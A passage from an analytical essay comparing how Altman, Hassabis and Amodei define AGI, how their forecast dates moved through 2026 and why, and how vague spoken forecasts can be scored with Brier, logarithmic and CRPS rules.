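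- The computing resources used to train it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work on separate tasks or join together on one, as people do.

The other two definitions include nothing like the last two items, which account for the "country" in Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter". One million copies working at ten times human speed, 168 hours a week, would do as much work as 42 million people on a 40-hour week, which is about the population of Canada. A laboratory with a model as able as Einstein but only enough chips to run a thousand copies wouldn't have powerful AI by this definition, so Amodei's dates are partly forecasts about data centres.

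| Element | OpenAI's charter | Hassabis | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of tasks | Most economically valuable work | Everything the human mind can do | Most relevant fields, and anything a person can do remotely |
| Human to compare with | Not specified | Human minds at their best | Nobel laureates, or the most capable people alive |
| Autonomy | "Highly autonomous" | Plans over long periods and keeps learning | Works alone for up to weeks |
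| Physical work | Not excluded | Must understand the physical world | Through a computer only |
| Originality | Not mentioned, though Altman values it | New theories | Unsolved theorems, very good novels |
| In use or in a lab | A lab is enough | A lab is enough | A lab is enough, if it could run millions of copies |

### The models of late 2026

The strongest models at the end of 2026 include OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. In ARC Prize's *Results*, all three score between 97% and 100% on ARC-AGI-3, where OpenAI's best model scored under 8% in July. These scores appear to come from the more helpful kind of harness. In the standard one, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to Mowshowitz's November reviews. These results are good evidence that the models can handle unfamiliar puzzles, but rather weak evidence about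 whether they can do people's jobs.

Mathematics provides the best evidence on originality. In November 2026 AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 LessWrong post by djbinder, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

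djbinder found that among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. So the models produce proofs and counterexamples in about the same proportions as people do, and their success doesn't come mostly from searching for counterexamples, which can take more patience than insight. This easily satisfies Amodei's requirement about unsolved theorems.

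These results, like the one on Navier–Stokes, don't satisfy Hassabis because they all answer questions that somebody had already asked. He wants to see a machine pose such a question itself, as Bernhard Riemann did with the Riemann hypothesis.

The evidence outside mathematics is patchier. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, reports OpenAI's figure that the September version of Astra scored 72.6% on part of OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. A model with that score would be a useful assistant, but probably not more skilled than the most capable people in the world. OpenAI also told reporters that Astra could lay out a printed circuit board in engineering software, which partly matches Amodei's point about designing equipment.

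| Element | OpenAI's charter | Hassabis | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of tasks | Undecidable until someone settles how to count "most work" | Unmet if models still can't learn continually | Undecidable, since few fields are as easy to check as mathematics |
| Human to compare with | Undecidable, as the charter doesn't choose one | Undecidable without something like the Einstein test | Met in mathematics, probably unmet in using a computer |
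| Autonomy | Probably met | Unmet while long tasks expose inconsistent reasoning | Met for short jobs, undecidable for weeks of work |
| Physical work | Unmet if it counts | Undecidable | Partly met |
| Originality | Met by Altman's standard of inventing things that matter | Unmet, because the big results answer existing questions | Met for theorems, undecidable for novels |
| In use or in a lab | Met | Met | Undecidable, as outsiders can't tell how many copies a company could run |

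Hassabis can therefore say AGI is a few years away and Brockman can say it has arrived without disagreeing about what Astra can do. Amodei's definition is the hardest for outsiders to check, because it depends on computing capacity as well as ability. Anthropic could partly address this by publishing how many copies of its best model it can run at once, and how fast. OpenAI could make its case easier to check by releasing Astra's GDPval scores and stating whether its definition includes physical work.

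## Have the dates converged, and what moved them?

The three men define AGI differently and have all said a lot about it, so almost any story about their dates has quotes to support it. The table below therefore uses one statement per man per period, which must be his own public forecast of when AGI (or, for Amodei, powerful AI) will arrive. This excludes forecasts of superintelligence, company goals such as OpenAI's research intern, the forecast Anthropic sent to the government, and Altman's remark that AGI may already have happened. If a man gave several dates in one period, the table uses a forecast with odds of about 50% over one without odds, and otherwise the latest one. The one exception is Amodei's forecast of August 2023, which was for a much weaker system but is the nearest thing to an AGI date he gave that year.

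| When he spoke | Altman | Hassabis | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | No date | By May 2033 (up to 10 years) | August 2025 to August 2026 (2 to 3 years) |
| 2024 | No date | By February 2034 (up to 10 years) | 2026 or 2027 (1.1 to 3.1 years) |
| 2025 | By January 2029 (up to 4 years) | 50% by the end of 2030 (5.4 years) | January 2027 to January 2028 (2 to 3 years) |
| January to June 2026 | No new date | 50% by about the end of 2030 (4.6 years) | About 50% by February 2028 or 2029 (2 or 3 years) |
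| July to December 2026 | By the end of 2026 (4.5 months) | October 2028 to October 2029 (2 to 3 years) | No new date; in June he had said June 2027 to June 2028 (1 to 2 years) |

In 2023 the last date in Hassabis's forecast was May 2033 and the last date in Amodei's was August 2026, 81 months earlier. By late 2026, assuming Amodei still held his June view, the difference was 16 months. Hassabis's date had moved 43 months earlier and Amodei's had moved 22 months later, so Amodei's change accounted for about a third of the convergence.

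But Amodei's 2023 date was for a machine that could pass for an educated person for an hour. From 2024, when he and Hassabis were both talking about human-level AI or better, the gap between their dates shrank by 58 months. Changes to Hassabis's forecast account for 52 of those months.

Even this exaggerates the change. In 2024 Hassabis said only that he wouldn't be surprised by AGI-like systems within ten years, whereas he now probably expects them in two to three. If his best guess in 2024 was already 2030, as DeepMind's twenty-year schedule implies, the gap has shrunk from about three years to a little over one.

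In 2024, Altman came closest to giving a date for AGI in December, at a New York Times conference. Heath, writing in The Verge, quoted his guess that AGI would come "sooner than most people in the world think" and would matter much less. A month later Altman said AGI would come during Trump's term, which put his last date between those of Amodei and Hassabis. The usual account is right that Altman and Hassabis have moved towards Amodei, but Altman's last date is now earlier than Amodei's. The gap between the earliest and latest of the three men's last dates was 35 months in 2025 and 34 months in late 2026, so the three haven't converged since 2025.

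### Were they far apart in early 2026?

Press accounts from early 2026 describe the forecasts as diverging. The Atlantic's *Do You Feel the AGI Yet?* said that the heads of the AI companies had roughly agreed on the late 2020s less than two years earlier, but "now the consensus is gone". According to the article, Amodei thought powerful AI could come by the end of 2026, Hassabis thought it might take another decade, and Altman thought AGI had gone "whooshing by". At Davos, Kahn also found a stark difference between Amodei, who expected AI to do Nobel-level research in several fields within two years, and Hassabis, who thought current systems were nowhere near AGI.

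Much of that distance comes from the choice of quotes. The end of 2026 was near the early end of what Amodei thought possible, and ten years was the far end of Hassabis's window. The dates they gave about even odds were the end of 2030 for Hassabis and February 2028 or February 2029 for Amodei, which are 22 to 34 months apart. Hassabis expected to wait roughly twice as long as Amodei, which is a substantial disagreement, but this disagreement wasn't new.

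The earlier consensus that The Atlantic described is also doubtful. In 2024 Altman had no public date for AGI, and Hassabis's only dated forecast ran to 2034. The magazine may have been referring to DeepMind's old target of about 2030, which would be consistent with its account.

### Similar dates for different things

The Atlantic also said the scattered dates showed how "squishy" the idea of AGI is. If so, forecasters who give the same date may not agree about the speed of progress. Suppose Altman and Hassabis both said 2029, but Altman meant an unreleased system that beats people at most paid work and Hassabis meant one with every ability of the human mind. Hassabis would be predicting faster progress, because he would expect the more difficult achievement by the same date.

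Different dates can also hide agreement. Altman expects something he'd call AGI by the end of 2026, and in February he thought early superintelligence was possible by the end of 2028. Hassabis's range for AGI starts in October 2028. They could expect the same machines in the same years and differ only over which of them to call AGI. 程 (2026) suggests something like this in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, a Chinese account of Hassabis's October interview, which puts his AGI on a separate timeline from the one OpenAI had already welcomed. According to 程, Hassabis regards high scores on the industry's standard fixed tests as improvements on narrow tasks at most.

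Altman's remarks show how much the threshold for AGI matters. In September 2025 he said he could "easily imagine" a world in which AI did 30% to 40% of the economy's tasks, according to Fortune (2025). Even a change that large would fall short of the "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter.

All three do seem to expect that by the end of 2029 AI will do most of what a very good researcher can do at a computer. Hassabis would want more than that before calling it AGI, and Amodei would want enough chips to run millions of copies.

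### What outsiders thought over the same years

People outside the labs also moved their dates earlier. Between 2022 and 2023, the AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts brought their 50% date forward by 13 years, from 2060 to 2047, which is more than any of the three leaders has moved a date. The researchers' date is still about 18 years after the end of Hassabis's latest window, though they were answering a harder question.

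Academics have also doubted that scaling is enough. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) reports that more than three-quarters of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. This counts against Amodei more than Hassabis, who has long thought that AGI might need another breakthrough or two. Someone who agrees with the majority could still expect AGI by 2030 if they expect the necessary breakthroughs by then.

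Metaculus is a website where people make forecasts and build up a track record. In 2020, its median date for AGI was about 50 years away. By the start of 2025, the median date was around 2031, close to Hassabis's forecast at the time.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters gave a 1% chance of AGI by 2030. The institute later set up a standing panel of AI experts and published its first results in November 2025. It asked the experts which of three scenarios would best describe the world at the end of 2030. On average, they expected 23% of the panel to choose the fastest, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into weeks. The people and the question had both changed, so we can't treat this as a rise from 1% to 23%. The panel took short timelines seriously but thought them less likely than not, a more cautious view than any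 of the three leaders holds.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts are much closer to the leaders'. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, leads this small forecasting group, best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario it published in April 2025. Its forecasts start with a milestone that comes before AGI, the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading AI company would sooner lay off its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026).

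The AI Futures Project moved the dates slightly earlier again in its next update, in mid-2026, which includes a simple calculation that shows where such dates come from. Suppose AI makes an engineer *u* times as fast, so that *u* − 1 is the extra speed. Kokotajlo's median guesses were that *u* was 2, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to *u* = 20. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, giving a date in the spring of 2028.

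The forecast date for the automated coder depends heavily on how much AI speeds up work today, and estimates of that vary a lot. Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 4 times, which would bring the date forward to the summer of 2027. The nonprofit METR, which tests AI models, measured a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times in a study of developers, though it thought its figures were too low because developers who rely on AI were less willing to take part. With a speed-up of 1.04 times, the automated coder would arrive in early 2030.

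The group also compared *AI 2027* with what had happened since. It found that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed, and that at 75% the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster in the update, was more cautious. He lowered his model's figures because he thought it was too confident, and gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. All of these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows down.

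The leaders expect AGI earlier than nearly every outside group does, and much earlier than academics do. Kokotajlo is the main exception. He expected automated coding at about the time Amodei expected powerful AI, so their forecasts differ by at most a year or two.

### Better models

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before they answer. Four months after o1's release, Altman gave a time frame for AGI for the first time. The timing suggests a connection, and there is good evidence that reasoning models sped up AI progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past results on four measures of AI ability, then checked how well each curve predicted results that hadn't been used to fit it. It found strong evidence of acceleration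 on three of the four measures, and that reasoning models drove it.

METR's "time horizon" is the best-known measure of AI progress, and forecasters rely on it heavily. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then has an AI agent attempt the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time each task takes people. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works, since an agent may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

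METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 131 days since 2023. Between GPT-5 and Mythos Preview, the horizon rose at least sevenfold in eight months, which means it doubled at least every 87 days, though a trend based on two models is unreliable.

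These doubling times imply quite different dates. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times Mythos Preview's 16 hours, so reaching that length takes about seven more doublings from April 2026.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | When the horizon reaches a working year |
|---|---|---|
| 87 days | GPT-5 to Mythos Preview | December 2027 |
| 131 days | Models since 2023 | October 2028 |
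| 196 days | Models since 2019 | January 2030 |

December 2027 is in the middle of Amodei's June window, October 2028 is the start of Hassabis's latest window, and January 2030 is near his old date. Someone could therefore move from "around 2030" to "two to three years" just by giving recent models more weight. Hassabis hasn't said he reasons this way, and there's no good reason to equate a one-year horizon with AGI. The AI Futures Project isn't even sure that any finite horizon would correspond to an automated coder. But the table shows that someone could honestly change their forecast as much as he did based on public evidence.

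The trend has serious weaknesses as a guide to AGI. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and agents do worse on messier tasks. Most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and results that no program can score. METR (2026) also notes that it has only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and that its estimates can be too high or too low by a factor of two. An error of that size moves each date in the table by only one doubling time (3 to 6.5 months), so the choice of trend matters much more.

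Worse, METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Poleg's *The Task Horizon* charts METR's results, and its newest point is from April 2026. The measure therefore stopped being reliable months before Altman and Hassabis announced their shortest timelines.

Some outside analysts expected the fast trend to end. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, said the trend suggested a median of about three years to AGI. But the post also predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of the labs' computing budgets, because labs could then no longer increase the computing used for it much faster than their total computing.

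The leaders' own reasons point the same way as the measurements. Hassabis mentioned agents, and several advances that arrived together sooner than he had expected. Altman had an unreleased model to go on. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, considered Astra the research intern that the company had been aiming for by September 2026, according to Latent Space's *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026). Hitting a difficult target on time is a fair reason to be more confident about the next one. (Latent Space took Altman to mean that OpenAI would *declare* AGI by December, which is a still easier forecast to fulfil.)

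Amodei's reason for his forecast has hardly changed since 2023. In June 2026 he pointed out that in four years models had gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. In January he had described "a smooth, unyielding increase" in AI's abilities behind the public's changes of mood, and said AI might be one to two years from building its successors by itself. The computing specialist Glenn Lockwood objected that if scaling laws may be jagged in the short run so long as they are smooth overall, people are reinterpreting them to avoid abandoning them, as they did with Moore's law, the old rule about the growth of computer chips. Six disappointing months could then always be dismissed as a short-term deviation.

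Amodei's dates are also odd if evidence moves everyone's forecasts. AI progress sped up on most measures between late 2024 and mid-2026, which should have brought his date forward, but it slipped by about six to eleven months. The most likely explanation is that he had been too optimistic to begin with. If so, the acceleration made up for most of his error, and the others changed their dates because they had expected less progress.

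### Money, recruits and rivals

A more cynical explanation is that short timelines are good for business. The German AI researcher Kristian Kersting told Barfield that companies have "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". An investor who expects AGI in 2045 has little reason to pay for a data centre in 2026, because its chips will be obsolete long before then. Short timelines also help with hiring, because ambitious researchers who believe them will want to work at one of the few companies that might build AGI.

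The forecasts also matter politically. Semafor noted that Amodei's January 2026 essay combined near-term forecasts with a call for controls on chip exports to China. Those controls would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. Quartz described the essay as a warning delivered "from a podium built out of venture capital".

A date a few years off is especially convenient. Axios observed in early 2025 that such a date is close enough to be tantalising but far enough away that most people will have forgotten the promise by the time it falls due, so the speaker can make it again. Amodei's dates fit this fairly well, because they have been roughly two years away since 2023. Altman's latest date doesn't, because four and a half months is too short for anyone to forget, though it does fit OpenAI's need for good news that summer.

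The three leaders may sincerely believe their dates, and their optimism may be part of why they lead AI companies. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, suggested to Barfield that people who are very optimistic about current methods are more likely to join the companies that use them. This probably explains much of the gap between forecasts from labs and universities. It explains changes over time less well, since the three men had chosen their careers long before 2023.

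The same problem affects the argument that the need for money moved the dates. OpenAI and Anthropic already needed investors in 2023, when Altman wouldn't give a date. A constant motive can explain why leaders' dates are earlier than other people's, but not why they moved. The sums did get much larger, so the motive may have grown stronger. But evidence about the models also changed, and it can explain why people with no company to finance moved their dates too.

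Imitation could account for movement without any change in motive, but it is a weak explanation for Hassabis's shorter forecast in October 2026. Once a rival says AGI is a few months away, a leader who says 2030 may seem to be running the slower lab. The order of events in 2026 suggests imitation, since Altman named the end of the year in August and Brockman welcomed everyone to the AGI era in September. But Hassabis had a better opportunity to copy his rivals in January 2025, when Altman named Trump's term and Amodei said two to three years, and his window got longer that spring. For most of the period he was willing to sound slower than the competition.

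Hassabis's change of job also weakens the commercial explanation. In August 2026 he gave up running Google DeepMind, so he had much less everyday need to promote its products. If he had been shortening his forecast for business reasons, it should, if anything, have lengthened after that, but it got shorter two months later. He does still have a commercial interest as Alphabet's chief scientist.

### Two replies to the cynic

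Some outside forecasters moved in the same direction as the leaders, which is a good argument in the leaders' defense, but some of these outsiders relied partly on information from the labs. The AI Futures Project uses Anthropic's staff survey as one source for its estimate of how much AI speeds up coding, and the leading AI company's revenue as another input. If Anthropic's staff overrate their own tools, the error will also affect the estimates of forecasters who have nothing to sell.

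The group has at least moved its forecasts both later and earlier. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when *AI 2027* came out, and by the end of 2025 it was late 2029 even for the automated coder. A forecaster who only wanted attention would have had no reason to push the date back. When news stories emphasized the delay, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that their views had shifted gradually. The group then brought its dates forward again in the spring.

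Defenders can also say that Amodei and Altman have asked for slower development, which would be strange if they were only trying to sell AI. In the December podcast that Sanders covered, Altman admitted that, as a "natural-born tech accelerationist", he found the need for limits hard to accept. But warnings can also help sell AI. Kersting thought the companies were in effect telling the public that AI was so dangerous that only they could be trusted to operate it. A call to slow down is much better evidence of sincerity if the speaker gives something up.

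So far Anthropic has given up little. In November, METR reported that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speed-up to AI's help with the work. METR's researchers had interviewed staff and studied about 11 weeks of internal data, from mid-August to late October (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). In the middle of that period, Amodei published his call for a slowdown.

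This looks hypocritical and may be. But METR compared Anthropic with itself a year earlier, so the finding can't show whether the company slowed down after 12 September. Amodei was also asking the whole industry to slow down. He could want that without wanting Anthropic to slow down alone, especially if he believes its competitors are less careful.

METR's report also strengthens the case that evidence moved the dates. METR accepts access and computing credits from the labs but no payment. Its researchers saw data that no outside forecaster had, and they found the acceleration that Amodei had described in September. The case had been weaker that spring. Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI's help to researchers was probably not enough to explain the jump to Mythos Preview. Only one of 18 researchers in an internal Anthropic survey thought that model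 could already replace an entry-level research scientist.

The share sale offers mixed evidence on whether Amodei set his dates to please investors. In the autumn of 2026, when that motive would have favored an exciting date, he gave no new date for powerful AI and spent those months asking for a slowdown. However, American securities rules restrict how executives can promote a company before it sells shares, so legal advice may partly explain why he gave no new date.

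### What would tell the explanations apart

Evidence probably explains most of the movement in the dates, while self-selection and commercial interest explain much of why the leaders started with earlier dates than academics. A long slowdown would be the best test, because as long as models keep improving quickly, leaders will give short dates whether they are forecasting honestly or promoting their companies.

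If METR builds longer tasks and its doubling time returns from 131 days to around 200 for a year, seven doublings would take about 16 months longer. If evidence drives the leaders' dates, the leaders should then push them back by about a year, at about the same time as the AI Futures Project does. If interest drives them, the leaders should keep saying "two to three years" while the outsiders' dates move later. If the leaders are imitating one another, their dates should follow one another's within weeks, even in months when nobody has released an important model.

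The companies' private forecasts could show sooner whether the public ones are salesmanship. To decide how many chips to order and how long to sign leases for, each company must assume when its models will reach certain abilities. If those internal dates matched the public ones, the charge of salesmanship would be hard to sustain. Amodei's caution about buying computing power already fits the odds he gave in public. Checking Altman's end-of-2026 forecast would reveal more, because OpenAI's planning documents from August must show whether anyone there was preparing to have AGI by then.

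## How can a spoken forecast such as "two to three years" be scored?

To score the remark "AGI is two to three years away", a grader needs to know which capability the speaker means, what test would show that an AI has it, who judges the test, what the exact deadline is and how likely the speaker thinks AGI is to arrive by then. Executives seldom give all these details, so the grader has to guess the missing ones, and a different guess can change the score a lot.

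### Turning a remark into a question

In March 2025, Anthropic forecast that powerful AI would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. The forecast had more detail than most, but Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, still had to do a good deal of work to make it gradable in its November 2025 post *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*

Anthropic had described an AI that matches Nobel Prize winners, but no test measures that directly, so Redwood listed what such an AI should be able to do. It should carry on AI research without human help, at least about as fast as people do. It should also do nearly all the remote work of a typical lab in most scientific fields, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. If AI obviously can't do any of this by the start of July 2027, a few months after Anthropic's "early 2027", Redwood will consider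 the forecast clearly wrong.

Redwood Research thinks that employees of AI companies could judge fairly easily whether AI had taken over their own research. Outsiders might have to wait, since a company can keep its best model private. Redwood found it harder to work out what probability Anthropic meant. Anthropic's phrase "we expect" suggests more than 50%, but Amodei and the company have also said "could", which may mean not much more than 25%. Redwood settled on about 50% for Anthropic's forecast and put its own estimate at 6%.

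The choice of test can change a forecast date by years. In autumn 2026 the median forecast on Metaculus was September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI and November 2030 for the first "general" AI. Both questions had more than 1,700 forecasters, so most of the three-year gap must come from the criteria. According to the copy of the rules in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, the criteria for "general" AI begin with a two-hour conversation in which judges use text, images and audio to try to tell the machine from a person. The rules also require a public announcement, so the internal system that Altman expects by the end of 2026 wouldn't count until OpenAI revealed it.

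A good criterion also has a pass mark. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI companies, and Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, proposed ten very different tasks and agreed that an AI able to do eight of them would be strong evidence of AGI. By contrast, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found no definition, test or threshold in Huang's and Brockman's statements that AGI had arrived.

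Some forecasters distrust fixed tests and prefer a human judge. The person who runs *In what year will we have AGI?*, a question on the betting site Manifold, treats passing a long, expert version of the conversation test as necessary but not sufficient. Using a judge avoids a verdict that meets the wording of the rules but misses their purpose, but bettors then have to predict the judge's decision as well as the technology. Superforecasters faced the same problem when they predicted when Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Naming a judge also does not guarantee that people will come to agree about the answer. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the spread of the superforecasters' answers to the Bostrom question shrank by 42% as they discussed it, while the spread of the subject experts' answers tripled.

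*On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* argues that a bad test of a concept is worse than none, and gives the example of measuring happiness by counting smiles. That is a fair warning for anyone trying to understand intelligence, but a grader can still use an imperfect test if everyone describes the result as a forecast about passing the test, not about AGI.

### Words that can't be wrong

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, argued in *Edge Master Class 2015* that famous pundits have learned to sound daring while risking very little, by describing something vivid but leaving out the conditions, the time frame or the likelihood. Forecasting tournaments prevent this by requiring entrants to give a probability that a well-defined outcome will happen by a set date.

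A forecast that uses "could" is especially hard to prove wrong, because the speaker claims only that the probability is above zero. Amodei's August 2023 forecast, "could happen in two or three years", is false only if the system had no chance of arriving in that time, and its failure to arrive would not prove that.

Phrases that do express a likelihood are only a little better. Good Judgment, a forecasting company that Tetlock co-founded, asked people at a workshop what probability they would attach to a "fair chance", a phrase from an assessment of the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion. Their answers ranged from 15% to 75%, according to *Vague verbiage in forecasting*. Sherman Kent of the CIA once proposed a chart to tie such phrases to numbers. His proposal was not adopted at the time, but American intelligence agencies have since taken his advice, according to Wharton's *How to Improve the Accuracy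 of Forecasts*. Interviewers can reasonably ask a chief executive for a percentage, since Amodei gave Patel several in February 2026.

### Scoring a probability

Once there is a number, the arithmetic is easy. Let *p* be the probability that a forecaster gives to an event, and let *y* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score, which dates from 1950 and comes from weather forecasting, is

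(*p* − *y*)².

It is a penalty, so 0 is the best score and 1 the worst. The logarithmic score is

ln(the probability given to what actually happened),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Here 0 is again the best score, but every other score is negative and higher is better. Some statisticians, including Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, put a minus sign in front and treat the logarithmic score as a penalty too.

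Redwood's version of the Anthropic forecast has two possible outcomes, "yes" if powerful AI exists by July 2027 and "no" if it doesn't.

| Forecast | Brier, if yes | Brier, if no | Logarithmic, if yes | Logarithmic, if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, at an assumed 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Redwood, at 6% | 0.88 | 0.004 | −2.81 | −0.06 |

Anthropic gets the same score either way, because its forecast of 50% favours neither answer. Redwood does very well if the answer is no and badly if it is yes. The two formulas differ most when someone is certain and wrong. The Brier penalty can't exceed 1, but a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets a logarithmic score of minus infinity. Metaculus avoids this by keeping yes-or-no forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%.

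Both formulas are proper scoring rules, which means forecasters expect to score best by stating what they really believe. Many natural-looking rules aren't proper. One example in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* is a rule that sets your score equal to the probability you gave to what happened. If you are asked whether a fair die will land on six and honestly answer 17%, you score 0.72 on average, but if you answer 5%, you score 0.80. Under the same rule, someone who thinks AGI is 60% likely by 2028 would expect 0.52 for saying so and 0.60 for claiming to be certain. Journalists create much the same incentive to exaggerate when they ask only whether a forecaster was right.

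The logarithmic score doesn't have this problem, and the proof takes only a few lines. Suppose a forecaster believes that the possible outcomes have probabilities *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on, but states *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on. By her own beliefs, she can expect a score of Σ*qᵢ* ln *pᵢ*, where honesty would have given her Σ*qᵢ* ln *qᵢ*. What she gains by being dishonest is therefore

Σ*qᵢ* ln(*pᵢ*/*qᵢ*) ≤ Σ*qᵢ*(*pᵢ*/*qᵢ* − 1) = Σ*pᵢ* − Σ*qᵢ* = 1 − 1 = 0.

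The inequality holds because ln *x* is never greater than *x* − 1. The two are equal only when *x* is 1, so she loses something on average unless every *p* equals the matching *q*.

### A narrow window against a wide one

Scoring a forecast of a date requires more than two outcomes, and the simplest approach is to treat each year as a separate outcome. For example, speaker A might say AGI is two to three years away, and speaker B might say five to ten. Neither gives a probability, so the grader assumes that each puts 70% on the stated range, 15% on the time before it and 15% on the ten years after it, with each percentage spread evenly across its period.

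A's window covers only the third year from now, so that year gets the whole 70%. B's window covers the sixth year through the tenth, so each of those five years gets 14%.

| When AGI arrives | A's probability for that year | A's logarithmic score | B's probability for that year | B's logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st or 2nd year | 7.5% | −2.59 | 3% | −3.51 |
| 3rd year | 70% | −0.36 | 3% | −3.51 |
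| 4th or 5th year | 1.5% | −4.20 | 3% | −3.51 |
| 6th to 10th year | 1.5% | −4.20 | 14% | −1.97 |
| 11th to 13th year | 1.5% | −4.20 | 1.5% | −4.20 |
| 14th to 20th year | 0% | Minus infinity | 1.5% | −4.20 |

If AGI comes in the third year, A scores −0.36 and B −3.51. If it comes in the seventh, A scores −4.20 and B −1.97. Both speakers were equally confident in their windows, but A named one year and B named five, so A scores much higher than B when right and lower when wrong. An ordinary scoring rule therefore already gives narrow windows larger rewards and penalties than wide ones, without any special rules for the heads of AI companies.

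For comparison, a forecaster who knows nothing and gives each of the 20 years 5% scores −3.00 whatever happens. A beats this baseline if AGI arrives in the first or second year, even though A's window was wrong. B scores below it if AGI arrives in any of the first five years.

The Brier score gives the same winners. When there are several outcomes, *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) sums the squared errors across them, so the worst possible penalty is 2. In the third year, A's penalty is 0.10 and B's is 1.04. In the seventh, A's is 1.47 and B's is 0.82.

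But these scores depend on the 70%, which the grader made up. If A had really meant 90%, with 5% on either side, the score for the seventh year would be −5.30 instead of −4.20. If A had meant only 40%, with 30% on either side, it would be −3.51. It would be better to publish all three scores than to pretend that A had chosen one of these percentages. The score of minus infinity also comes from the grader's assumptions, since A never ruled out the fourteenth year. A sensible grader would reserve a few per cent for "later or never". With 5% reserved, A would score −3.00 if AGI hadn't arrived by the end of the last year listed.

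### Credit for a near miss

A gets −4.20 whether AGI comes in the fourth year or the thirteenth, which seems harsh on a speaker who was only a year out. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, takes distance into account. If F(*x*) is the forecaster's probability that AGI will exist by date *x*, and AGI actually arrives on date *y*, then

CRPS = ∫(F(*x*) − 1{*y* ≤ *x*})² d*x*.

The term 1{*y* ≤ *x*} is 0 for dates before AGI arrives and 1 from then on. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that the score therefore adds up the Brier scores for the question "Will AGI have arrived by date *x*?" over every possible date. A lower score is better.

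Adding up the Brier scores at the end of each year, instead of continuously, gives A 0.11 if AGI arrives in the third year, 0.81 in the fourth and 3.09 in the seventh. B gets 3.51, 2.69 and 0.81 in the same years. A therefore scores as well when AGI arrives a year late as B does when it arrives in the middle of B's window, which seems about right for someone who has to plan a budget around the date. The grader must stop the sum at a fixed year, because a forecaster who gives any chance to "never" would otherwise receive an infinite penalty.

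*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) criticises the CRPS for scoring a forecast well when the outcome falls near its middle, even if the forecaster thought that outcome unlikely. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to today's methods producing AGI in the second year or a new approach producing it in the tenth, and rules out the years in between. If AGI comes in the sixth year, the forecaster's CRPS is 2.0, the same as if it had come in the second or tenth, but the logarithmic score is minus infinity. The paper recommends that graders always include the logarithmic score, partly because different proper rules can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently. It seems best to report both scores for AGI dates.

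### When the window rolls forward

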